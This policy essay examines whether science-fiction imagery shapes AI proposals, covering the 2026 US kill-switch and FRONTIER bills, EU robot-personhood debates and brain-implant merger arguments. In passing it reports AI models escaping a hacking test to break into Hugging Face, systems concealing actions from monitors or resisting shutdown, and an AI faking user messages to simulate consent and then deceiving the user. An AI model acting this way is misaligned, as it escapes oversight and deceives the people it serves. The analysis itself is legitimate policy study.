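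In July, two OpenAI models left the environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21 and called the incident "unprecedented". On July 23, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu presented it as an urgent response to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", as Rozen (2026) reported in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*.

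A draft of the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is date-stamped July 13 and already includes the title, the duties for companies and the government's power to order a shutdown. The incident can't be why the sponsors chose this remedy, unless they had heard about it privately. It could still explain why they introduced the bill that week and why so many reporters noticed.

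Specialists already knew of similar requirements. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires that the people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar. The same year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) discusses his decision. The remedy existed before the concern it was attached to, as in Kingdon's account of policymaking.

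On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their AI systems. The bill was called the AI Emergency Button Act, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy asked for *unanimous consent*, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, which blocked the bill.

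Paul's stated reason was mostly procedural. He told reporters that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor, and that Congress should first hear from people in the industry and debate how to regulate it. Kennedy said that Republican senators had no appetite for doing anything about AI. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports both remarks. The defeat is therefore weak evidence of whether senators liked the idea of a switch. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported that morning that Congress had essentially no time left to pass AI legislation before the November elections.

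Neither bill has become law. In late November, Lieu's was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and he wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Lieu could reintroduce his from a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the House. He also plans a broader bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year, according to Saxena's *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (2026).

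### What the House bill requires

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the detailed rules and would update them every year.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also have to report a *covered incident* within 15 days of learning of it. The bill defines four kinds:

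- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a *loss-of-control scenario*

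If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to respond in proportion to it. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. The company must obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records for investigators, and tell users if it can. The department then checks that the company has complied and reports to Congress.

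Despite its title, the bill provides for much more than an off switch. It requires the department to consider a graduated set of responses, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department must also consider whether these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. The main section has a technical heading, "Shutdown-capability standard and graduated deployment-corrections framework".

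The fines would hit smaller companies harder than larger ones. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that earns $500 million a year from its system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for defying an order would be about 15 times its income from the system. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of about $65 billion by September, or about $178 million a day, so the same fine would be about 11% of its revenue. The government could also take a company to court.

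The bill may not cover the July incident that made it famous. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which a company looks for its system's faults, and it covers only companies that offer the system to outsiders. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the incident began during such a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models left the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But "other structured testing" has no such definition, and the drafters would presumably have settled the point if they had meant the bill for this incident.

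Lieu's office nonetheless wrote in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind both the July incident and the June shutdown. The government had acted in June because people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, but weak safeguards alone are not one of the four kinds of incident that would allow an emergency order. We would expect this loose fit if the sponsors wrote the remedy first and then used the latest news to argue for it.

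### The FRONTIER Act

On the same day, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced another bipartisan House bill on advanced AI, the FRONTIER Act, with four other members. It would require developers to publish information about their models, manage risks and report serious incidents. Large enough developers would also have to undergo independent audits. Obernolte's office described the bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

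The two bills make a natural comparison because they have the same dates, both respond to the danger of advanced AI causing a catastrophe, and supporters of both mentioned the OpenAI incident. But an off switch has much higher image fit than an audit.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cosponsors at introduction | 1 | 5 |
| Main requirements | Ability to shut systems down, incident reports | Public information, audits, incident reports |
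| Who could order a shutdown | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| When | After a covered incident | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Models used only inside a company | Apparently not covered | Covered |
| State laws | No ban on state AI safety rules | Original version blocks new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Progress | In committee | In committee, with a revision planned |

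The FRONTIER Act also contains a shutdown power. Trahan's office explains in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. Policy Gradients, a think tank's policy blog, calls this provision "unique", though Lieu and Moran's bill has a similar one. The House had two proposals for shutting down AI on the same day, though this was hardly clear from the headlines.

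The less dramatic bill also seems to fit the July incident better. Its definition of a serious incident includes losing control of a model, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* concludes that developers would have to report any model that breaks out of its testing environment, though its author isn't a lawyer.

Nobody appears to have counted the news coverage of the two bills. Politico, Reuters and Roll Call reported on the kill switch bill the day it was introduced. The Next Web followed a day later with Stan's *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (2026), under the headline "A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch". The FRONTIER Act also got coverage, including Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, and policy blogs examined it in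 detail.

Victoria Baeza Garcia of the Washington Examiner covered both bills on July 23, in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) and *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Only the kill switch headline mentions the incident. That might be because a switch makes sense as the next scene in a story after an escape, or because Lieu promoted his bill as a response to the incident, while Obernolte and Trahan mostly promoted theirs as a national standard.

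The more vivid bill had fewer cosponsors, and neither bill had left committee. LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action after its referral on July 23. In November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand. Lieu had said he would reject any bill that stopped states from going further than federal standards, so the dispute over state laws may have held the FRONTIER Act back more than its dullness did.

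One pair of bills is a very weak test, because the more vivid bill would get more coverage about half the time even if image fit had no effect. If researchers found ten such pairs, chance alone would put the vivid bill ahead in at least nine only about one time in 93. They would also need pairs with similar sponsors, and these two bills differ in their sponsors, committees, length and effect on state law.

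Moran's kill switch bill could also be paired with a duller bill he introduced in June. The House *AI Incident Reporting Act* would require certain developers to send reports to the Secretary of Commerce. Politico mentioned it in passing in its article about the kill switch. The two bills share a sponsor, but OpenAI disclosed the incident between their introductions, and the disclosure would have drawn attention to whatever Moran introduced next.

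### Which explanation fits best?

The incident best explains the attention in July, but it does little to explain the choice of remedy, which the June shutdown and the earlier laws explain better. Science-fiction imagery may have increased the coverage, but the evidence for this is mostly headlines.

The incident also raised interest in other remedies, as a focusing event should. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the incident led lawmakers to push for incident reports and mandatory testing. But this interest didn't quickly lead to a law. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Warner said this eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, so he apparently didn't think Congress had had such a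 moment yet.

References to films are easier to find in what journalists and opponents wrote than in what the sponsors said. The full Fox News headline about Kennedy's attempt mentions "'Terminator' fears". The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an AI attacking air traffic control and the electricity grid, then attributes the bill to such science-fiction scenarios. Ridicule like this could also hurt a proposal. In the statements Lieu's office published, supporters compared the switch to a car's brakes.

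That summer, "kill switch" could also mean the US government cutting off its allies' access to AI models. Politico reported that foreign governments were growing wary of Washington's apparent control over AI models used around the world, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch". This meaning involves no rogue machine, so a researcher who counted every use of the phrase as science-fiction imagery would overestimate the influence of films.

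Researchers could test the effect of the bill's title by showing some people a summary titled "AI Kill Switch Act" and others the same summary titled "Shutdown-Capability Standard". They could then compare how many people in each group wanted to read more and how many supported the bill. Carpenter's surveys on "killer robots" suggest that the title might affect news coverage more than support.

#### The campaign groups

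Five advocacy organizations provided statements for the announcement: the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Politico saw the text before other news outlets did. Someone had therefore organized support and publicity before the bill was public. Later, 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* urged the public to back the bill.

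None of this shows that the groups wrote the bill, paid to promote it or preferred it because it was vivid. Some wanted much more than a switch. ControlAI's US director called the bill a step in the right direction but wanted more done about the risk of human extinction. A group with that aim might support a switch because legislators already understand it.

Lieu's office also cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI. The announcement doesn't include the question's wording or the share of voters who supported audits or incident reports, so the 86% figure can't show that voters prefer a kill switch to those measures.

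In another poll, published by Politico on September 16, about six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half said that development should pause (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*). Kennedy made his attempt the same day, so the results can't have prompted it, though he may have sensed the same mood. They also don't show whether people's fears came from films, the summer's incidents or AI companies' warnings.

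#### The sponsors' case

The simplest explanation is that people want to be able to stop a dangerous machine. Lieu argued that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transport. He said such systems can behave dangerously or resist human intervention, so they need kill switches, and the government needs "clear authority and process" to use them. Moran described the bill as stewardship that would let AI keep advancing. The head of the AI Policy Network also argued that companies able to stop their AI agents would win customers who would otherwise be afraid to rely on them.

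A law requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems might change little at first, since Anthropic cut off all its users in June without one. But the law would make companies keep this ability as their systems grow more complicated and more businesses depend on them. A company might otherwise neglect it to save money.

The case for the government's new power is stronger, and it doesn't depend on science fiction. In June the government used an export law to impose something close to a shutdown, and a rule about foreigners ended up cutting off everyone. The bill would instead specify what kinds of incident justify an order, require a proportionate response and give the company a right to appeal. Even people who think rogue AI is a fantasy might prefer this to improvised orders.

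#### Who decides, what is shut off, and when

In Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier write that it is dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Lieu and Moran's bill partly specifies all three.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Requiring the company to obey first makes sense in a real emergency, but if the Secretary has made a mistake or is punishing a company for political reasons, the rule could leave hospitals and businesses for weeks without a system they depend on.

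The order could apply to anything from a single account to a whole system, but only if the company controls it. If a developer has published a model for anyone to download, stopping the developer's servers doesn't affect the copies on other people's computers. The bill requires the department to consider how companies release their models when it updates the definitions of who and what the law covers, but this doesn't solve the problem.

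The timing is the least clear. The Secretary could act only after determining that an incident has occurred, which is too late if the first incident is the catastrophe. Yet the definition of a loss-of-control scenario is so broad that it might include trivial failures. For example, an AI travel agent that books the most comfortable flights when told to book the cheapest has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. The requirement of a proportionate response should prevent a national shutdown over such a failure, but the Secretary would decide what is proportionate.

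## What became of robot personhood and merging with machines?

Lieu's kill switch bill is too recent to have an outcome. Two older proposals, making robots legal persons and joining human brains to AI, resemble fiction at least as closely and have had about ten years to succeed or fail.

### Who pays when a robot causes harm?

On February 16, 2017, the European Parliament voted by more than three to one to adopt *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose rules on liability for robots. The resolution's first paragraph mentions Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robots as evidence that "people have fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines".

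A footnote in Parliament's resolution lists Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, fictional rules that a robot may not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other rules. Parliament didn't use the laws as a model for legislation, which would have been odd because many of Asimov's plots depend on them going wrong. It wrote that they "must be regarded as being directed at the designers, producers and operators" of robots, since nobody can turn them into machine code. In 2010, a group convened by two British research councils had similarly replaced Asimov's laws with five principles for the people who design, sell and use robots. One principle was that humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and a code of conduct attached to Parliament's resolution has almost the same wording.

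Parliament concluded that the traditional rules on liability "will not suffice" when a robot can make its own decisions. Suppose a delivery robot learns from experience that crossing a playground saves time, and it knocks over a child. To claim compensation under the ordinary rules, her parents need to find somebody who could have foreseen and prevented the accident. The manufacturer can reply that the robot didn't cross playgrounds when it left the factory, and the owner can reply that he never taught it to. A 1985 EU directive would let the parents claim from the manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless, but they would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

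This was an exaggeration, judging by other parts of the resolution. Parliament acknowledged that product liability already applied to robots, and that courts could hold manufacturers, owners and users *strictly liable*, meaning liable even if they weren't at fault. The parents' main difficulty would be proving their case, and a government can make that easier without changing a robot's legal status.

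### Electronic persons

Parliament asked the Commission to consider all possible legal solutions and listed six. Five of them concern money:

- compulsory insurance, as for cars
- a compensation fund for damage that insurance doesn't cover
- limited liability for people who pay into the fund or insure the robot
- a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each kind of robot
- a public register that links each robot to its fund

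The sixth was to give at least the most sophisticated robots, "in the long run", the status of *electronic persons*, responsible for compensating for any damage they cause. The resolution also states that for now a human must be responsible. Its annex, which sets out what the new law should contain, recommends insurance and a fund but leaves out electronic persons.

News coverage often led with the sixth option. When a draft appeared in 2016, a Reuters story ran under the headline *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as 'Electronic Persons' in Europe* (Fortune, 2016). TheJournal.ie ran *Robots should be given legal status as 'electronic persons'*, with "kill switches" also in the headline and a picture credited to the film studio 20th Century Fox. Nextgov (2017) used the *Star Wars* line "We don't serve their kind here", which a barman says to turn away two robots. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg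 member who wrote the report behind the resolution, had to explain that it wasn't a science-fiction thought experiment.

The six options came from the same sponsor on the same date and rested on the same diagnosis, so they come closer to a fair test of image fit than the two House bills on AI did. The result favors the hypothesis, though nobody appears to have counted the coverage. But electronic personhood was also the most legally radical of the six, and reporters look for novelty. Insuring robots like cars might have made a dull headline even if no film had ever featured a robot.

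#### The experts' letter

In the spring of 2018, robotics researchers, lawyers and ethicists asked the Commission in an open letter not to create electronic persons. Gizmodo reported 156 signatories, and the number had reached 257 by June, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018). Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote the letter. She had already advised Parliament against the idea in a 2016 study for its Legal Affairs Committee, *European civil law rules in robotics*.

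The signatories rejected the claim that nobody could prove who was liable for a self-learning robot. They thought it overrated what robots could do and reflected "a robot perception distorted by Science-Fiction". That accusation supplied the headline of The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, but the legal part of the letter doesn't depend on it. UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces the argument, which considers three existing models for a robot's legal status:

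| Model | The signatories' objection |
|---|---|
| A human being | The robot would acquire human rights, such as rights to dignity and pay, which would conflict with people's own |
| A company | A company has people behind it who represent and direct it, and a robot doesn't |
| A trust, in which one party manages property for another | It is complicated, and a human trustee would still be responsible in the end |

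The objection about human rights doesn't apply here, because Parliament hadn't proposed treating robots like human beings. In the European Parliament's interview *Mady Delvaux : « Un cadre légal en matière de robotique est nécessaire »* (2017), Delvaux described a limited status, at least for paying compensation, on the same principle as for companies. Companies are legal persons in most countries, but nobody considers them human. A legislature could likewise let a robot hold money and be sued without giving it dignity or a vote.

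The comparison with companies has a different weakness. A company can usually pay damages from its own assets, but a robot could pay only if somebody had first given it money or insured it. Suppose a flaw in a robot has a 50% chance of causing €200,000 of damage, and its manufacturer could fix the flaw for €60,000. A manufacturer that must pay for the damage expects to lose €100,000, so it fixes the flaw. If only the robot is liable, and the manufacturer has put €50,000 into the robot's fund, the manufacturer expects to lose €25,000 and has no financial reason to fix the flaw. An accident would then leave the victim €150,000 short.

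Kate Darling, a robot ethics researcher who didn't sign the letter, told Gizmodo that electronic personhood would give manufacturers the wrong incentives. She also doubted that unpredictable behavior was a new problem, since a cat makes its own decisions and nobody holds it legally responsible. Insurers could restore part of the incentive to build safe robots by charging more for dangerous ones, whether or not the robots are legal persons. Once a robot has insurance and a fund, it is hard to see what personhood adds for the victim.

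Delvaux replied that Parliament had only asked for a study and that the experts had read only part of her report, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. She didn't defend the idea on its merits. She had sponsored the resolution, but instead of its most famous remedy, she preferred to hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the harm.

### What European lawmakers chose instead

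The Commission gave the problem to outside experts, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), they concluded that AI didn't need legal personality, because existing people or organizations could and should answer for any harm. They recommended several more conventional remedies, including strict liability for anyone who operates risky machines in public places. They also wanted manufacturers to build machines that log what they do. If a log was missing, the court would assume that it would have supported the victim's case, unless the other side proved otherwise.

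The European Parliament also came to see legal personality for AI as unnecessary. Its second resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), passed by 626 votes to 25, reasons that harm from an AI system is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with it. *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, a blog post from the Brussels university VUB, disagrees and calls the amended rules "ad hoc patches".

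Less dramatic proposals could fail too. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive to help victims prove that somebody's fault had led an AI system to harm them. It would have let courts presume the causal link unless the defendant disproved it, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it that October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports that the Commission's stated reason was "No foreseeable agreement", at a time when technology companies were pressing for simpler rules.

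The remedy that became law was a revision of the 1985 rules on defective products. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. It would help the parents of the child in the playground in several ways:

| The parents' difficulty | What the new directive provides |
|---|---|
| The fault is in the robot's software | Software counts as a product |
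| The robot picked up the habit after the sale | Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and manufacturers remain liable for software they still control |
| Only the manufacturer has the records | A court can order it to disclose them, and presumes a defect if it refuses |
| The technology is too complex for them to prove their case | A court presumes a defect, or the causal link, if they show that it is likely |
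| The manufacturer is outside the EU | They can also claim from the importer |

The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The expert group had advised against this defense. The defense preserves part of the gap that Parliament identified in 2017, because a robot that learns may do things that nobody could have predicted.

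The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and loss of personal data, and only human beings can claim under it. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into in July 2026, therefore couldn't have used it. The models were also still in testing, and a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it hasn't put on the market or into use. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) says that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified debate about who is responsible for harm, including during testing.

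*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new AI liability act in October 2026. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. They disagreed about whether AI companies need another law, and were no longer debating whether a robot could be a defendant.

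Some US states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying it to AI and other things, which in Utah include plants, bodies of water and the weather. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or running a company, and leave owners and developers responsible for harm. The liability rule would matter to an injured person, but a ban on personhood alone wouldn't help her prove her case.

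### Musk's and Altman's case for merging with AI

In June 2016 Elon Musk told a technology conference that people might need a "neural lace", a mesh in the brain that connects it to computers. He took the term from Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels. That year he co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants. He has explained in interviews and at company events why they could protect people from AI, and the argument has roughly five steps:

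1. AI will become far more capable than people.
2. Even a friendly AI would then leave people behind, with about as much influence as house cats have.
3. Phones and computers already extend people's minds, but the connection is slow, because people can get information out only by speaking, typing or tapping with their thumbs.
4. An implant would speed up the connection. AI would become a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system, which handles drives and emotions, and the cortex, which handles reasoning.
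5. If implants were widespread, AI would carry out the combined will of humanity instead of its own or that of a small group.

The case for merging with machines combines a prediction that AI will leave people behind with an argument for a single remedy. A skeptic could accept the prediction and still doubt that how slowly people type with their thumbs has much to do with it. Banks's novels don't support the remedy either, because in them superintelligent machines called Minds run society, and the people with neural laces live comfortably but aren't in charge.

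Sam Altman made a similar case in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post. He thought superhuman AI was coming unless people destroyed themselves first. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and AI should become one team. But he thought the merger had already begun with phones and social media, and that it could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. So even if his argument is right, it doesn't support implants in particular.

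Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, which announced itself in January 2026 with about $250 million in funding. OpenAI, which Altman runs, was a major investor. Merge Labs hopes to connect with brain cells using molecules and ultrasound, without inserting electrodes into brain tissue. It presents the work as a way to increase human ability and agency, and expects the work to take decades.

### Would a faster link give people control?

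Nick Bostrom raised several objections to brain implants in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He was asking whether implants could make people superintelligent, but most of his points also apply to whether they could keep AI under control. Implants carry a risk of infection and bleeding that might be reasonable for a paralyzed person but not for a healthy one. Healthy people can also get most of the benefits from a device outside the body. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specializes in interpreting them. Bostrom's view was that people are limited by how fast they can understand information, so sending it to the brain faster would do little.

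He considered the reply that a brain might gradually learn to use a new connection, as a baby's brain learns to use its eyes. He answered that if it could, engineers might as well show the same information on a screen and let the brain learn from that.

These objections mostly concern information going in, while Musk emphasizes information coming out. He has estimated that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day, and he expects an AI to find talking to people unbearably slow. But speech can carry about 39 bits per second. If people average less than one, they leave most of that capacity unused, which suggests that the speed of speech isn't what limits them. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister reviewed measurements of tasks such as typing and video games and concluded that human thought and action run at about 10 bits per second. They predicted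 that Musk would communicate through an implant at about the same speed, and so might as well use a telephone.

Simple arithmetic shows how little a perfect output link might add. Suppose a manager approves plans drawn up by an AI, and each plan takes her four minutes to read and consider and one minute to answer. If *c* is the share of her time that she spends answering, an instantaneous link would multiply the number of plans she can handle by

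1 / (1 − c)

With c = 0.2 the multiplier is 1.25, so she would handle 15 plans an hour instead of 12. If the AI produces 1,000 plans an hour, she would check 1.5% of them instead of 1.2%. If the AI's output doubled every year, that growth would cancel the improvement in about four months. The link would help much more if she spent most of her time answering, as a person who can't move her hands might.

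Even an infinitely fast connection between a person's brain and an AI wouldn't help the person judge which of the AI's plans to reject. A beginner with an instant connection to a chess computer could overrule its moves at once, but would rarely know when to. A two-way connection would also give a hostile or hacked AI a faster route into the person's brain than a screen does.

Musk's best reply is that a clever system can serve a simpler one, as the brain's cortex does when it spends a great deal of effort satisfying the much less clever limbic system's desires for food, comfort and company. He is right that this can happen, but the two layers evolved together in one body and die together, and that shared fate explains their cooperation better than the speed of their connection does. An AI with a fast link to a person doesn't share her fate, so engineers would still have to make it want what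 she wants. The implant won't protect her if they fail, and a keyboard is enough for giving the AI instructions if they succeed.

A narrower case for implants remains if the AI is already trustworthy. A faster link could then let people give it more detailed instructions and take part in more decisions, which some might value for its own sake. But the control problem would first have to be solved by other means. The computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake somewhere.

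### The implants so far

Neuralink's implant reads signals from the brain through 1,024 electrodes on very thin threads. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed below the shoulders, received the first implant in January 2024 and was soon playing chess on a computer by thought. Many of the threads slipped out of place within weeks, and engineers had to rewrite the software to restore his control. He later reached 8 bits per second with a cursor, while Neuralink's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Twenty-one people had joined the company's trials by late January 2026.

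Other researchers have used implants to restore speech. In 2023 two teams in California turned the attempted speech of women who could no longer speak intelligibly into text at 62 and 78 words per minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. These devices can change the life of someone who has lost the use of her hands or voice, but they don't yet let a healthy person communicate faster than she already can.

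Musk's fifth step also requires implants to be widespread. Neuralink told investors in 2025 that it hoped to perform 20,000 operations a year by 2031. At that rate, reaching a million people would take 50 years. Engineers may make the operation much faster and cheaper, but AI is advancing in the meantime, so a remedy that depends on billions of users could easily come too late.

### When the people who give the warning sell the remedy

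Musk and Altman both run companies that build advanced AI, warn that it could leave people behind, and have founded companies that would sell protection against that. Their commercial interests could therefore explain why they favor merging with machines, but so could the idea's resemblance to science fiction. Merit is the third possible explanation, and the three are hard to separate here, though merit seems the weakest.

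The timing is some evidence that Altman was sincere. He published *The Merge* about eight years before Merge Labs announced itself, so he didn't invent the argument to promote the company. Musk's case is less clear, since he spoke about the neural lace only weeks before Neuralink's incorporation. Even if both men were sincere, they may not have compared implants with other remedies, such as better tools for overseeing AI or slower development.

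Science-fiction imagery can also mislead opponents. Someone who rejects brain implants because they remind her of the Borg is generalizing from fictional evidence, and her objection has no bearing on whether Arbaugh should have one.

Neuralink gets far more attention than Synchron and Paradromics, which also make brain implants but present them as medical devices for people with paralysis, without promising to protect humanity from AI. Musk's story about AI could explain the difference, but he was one of the most famous people in the world before he told it.

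## Does resemblance to science fiction help a proposal or hurt it?

Resemblance to science fiction can also make people take a proposal less seriously, and opponents of AI regulation make use of this. Some of the most discussed AI proposals, such as a Manhattan Project for AI, take their imagery from history instead of fiction. Both facts are evidence against the simple hypothesis that resembling science fiction helps a proposal.

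### *The Terminator* as an objection

While Americans were debating whether to slow AI development, the columnist Steven Greenhut told Californians to calm down in R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (September 18, 2026). R Street is a free-market think tank. Greenhut mentioned a British report that counts 1,664 incidents in 2026 in which an AI system escaped its users' control, and wrote that the report reads like the scene in *The Terminator* just before the computer network Skynet becomes self-aware.

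Comparing the report to the film makes it sound silly, but has no bearing on whether the incidents happened. For example, an investigator could check the incident in which an AI inserted fake messages from its user to simulate consent, then told the user that he had written them.

Greenhut's case against new AI laws doesn't depend on *The Terminator* either. He expects vague rules to cause lawsuits, hold back useful products and protect big companies from start-ups. He also doubts that a government that struggles to modernize the computers at its motor vehicle department can control machines that confuse even their makers. These are serious objections, though the makers' confusion is also a reason to worry about the makers. The film supplies the article's headline and tone, so it may have attracted readers to an argument against regulation, just as it might attract them to one in favor.

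Dario Amodei, who wants some regulation, thinks the language of science fiction has hurt his side. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he advised people to avoid "sci-fi" baggage when describing a future with powerful AI. He thought that talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes readers take a claim less seriously, even if the technology is possible, and carries unstated assumptions about what kind of future people should want.

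In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei blamed language reminiscent of religion or science fiction for a political backlash. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using this language and calling for extreme actions without enough evidence. By 2025, the opportunities of AI, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions.

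This is plausible but untested. Americans also elected a new president in 2024, and competition with China gave both parties a reason to favor faster development. Interest in slowing AI then returned in 2026, after incidents that resembled films more closely than anything in 2023. Events seem to have mattered more than vocabulary. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that "doomerism", Amodei's word for the attitude he was criticizing, is a slur. Calling an argument religious or fictional doesn't answer it, but Amodei also argues that the case for inevitable disaster wrongly assumes that an AI will pursue a single narrow goal.

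Amodei uses science fiction himself. He opens the 2026 essay with a scene from the film *Contact* and names the section on uncontrollable AI after HAL's line "I'm sorry, Dave". He also suggests that fiction could help create the danger, because AI models learn from many stories about machines that rebel and might form expectations about their own behavior from them. If so, those stories could be why a system resembles a film villain, and the resemblance would be no reason to dismiss the danger.

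### Are warnings about AI doom just stories?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for relying on stories where it needs evidence. One of the book's three parts is a story about an invented AI called Sable. The chapter on why an AI would develop dangerous goals includes an 800-word conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but describes almost no experiments.

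Barnett and colleagues object mainly that nobody can test the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares expect today's training methods to produce AI with strange goals, which would kill everyone once it became powerful enough. If the theory makes predictions only about future systems, nothing that present systems do can refute it. Barnett and colleagues compare believing it to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. He might, but without specific evidence of a plot, the rest of the office has no reason to believe it.

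Barnett and colleagues also dispute the evidence that the book does offer. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of AI systems blackmailing, cheating and flattering as signs of alien motives, but the critics see these as familiar human faults. The critics also do not accept that engineers will get only one chance to make a superhuman AI safe. They expect AI to pass through many levels of power between helpless and unstoppable, which would give engineers time to find and correct flaws, as they did with cars and planes.

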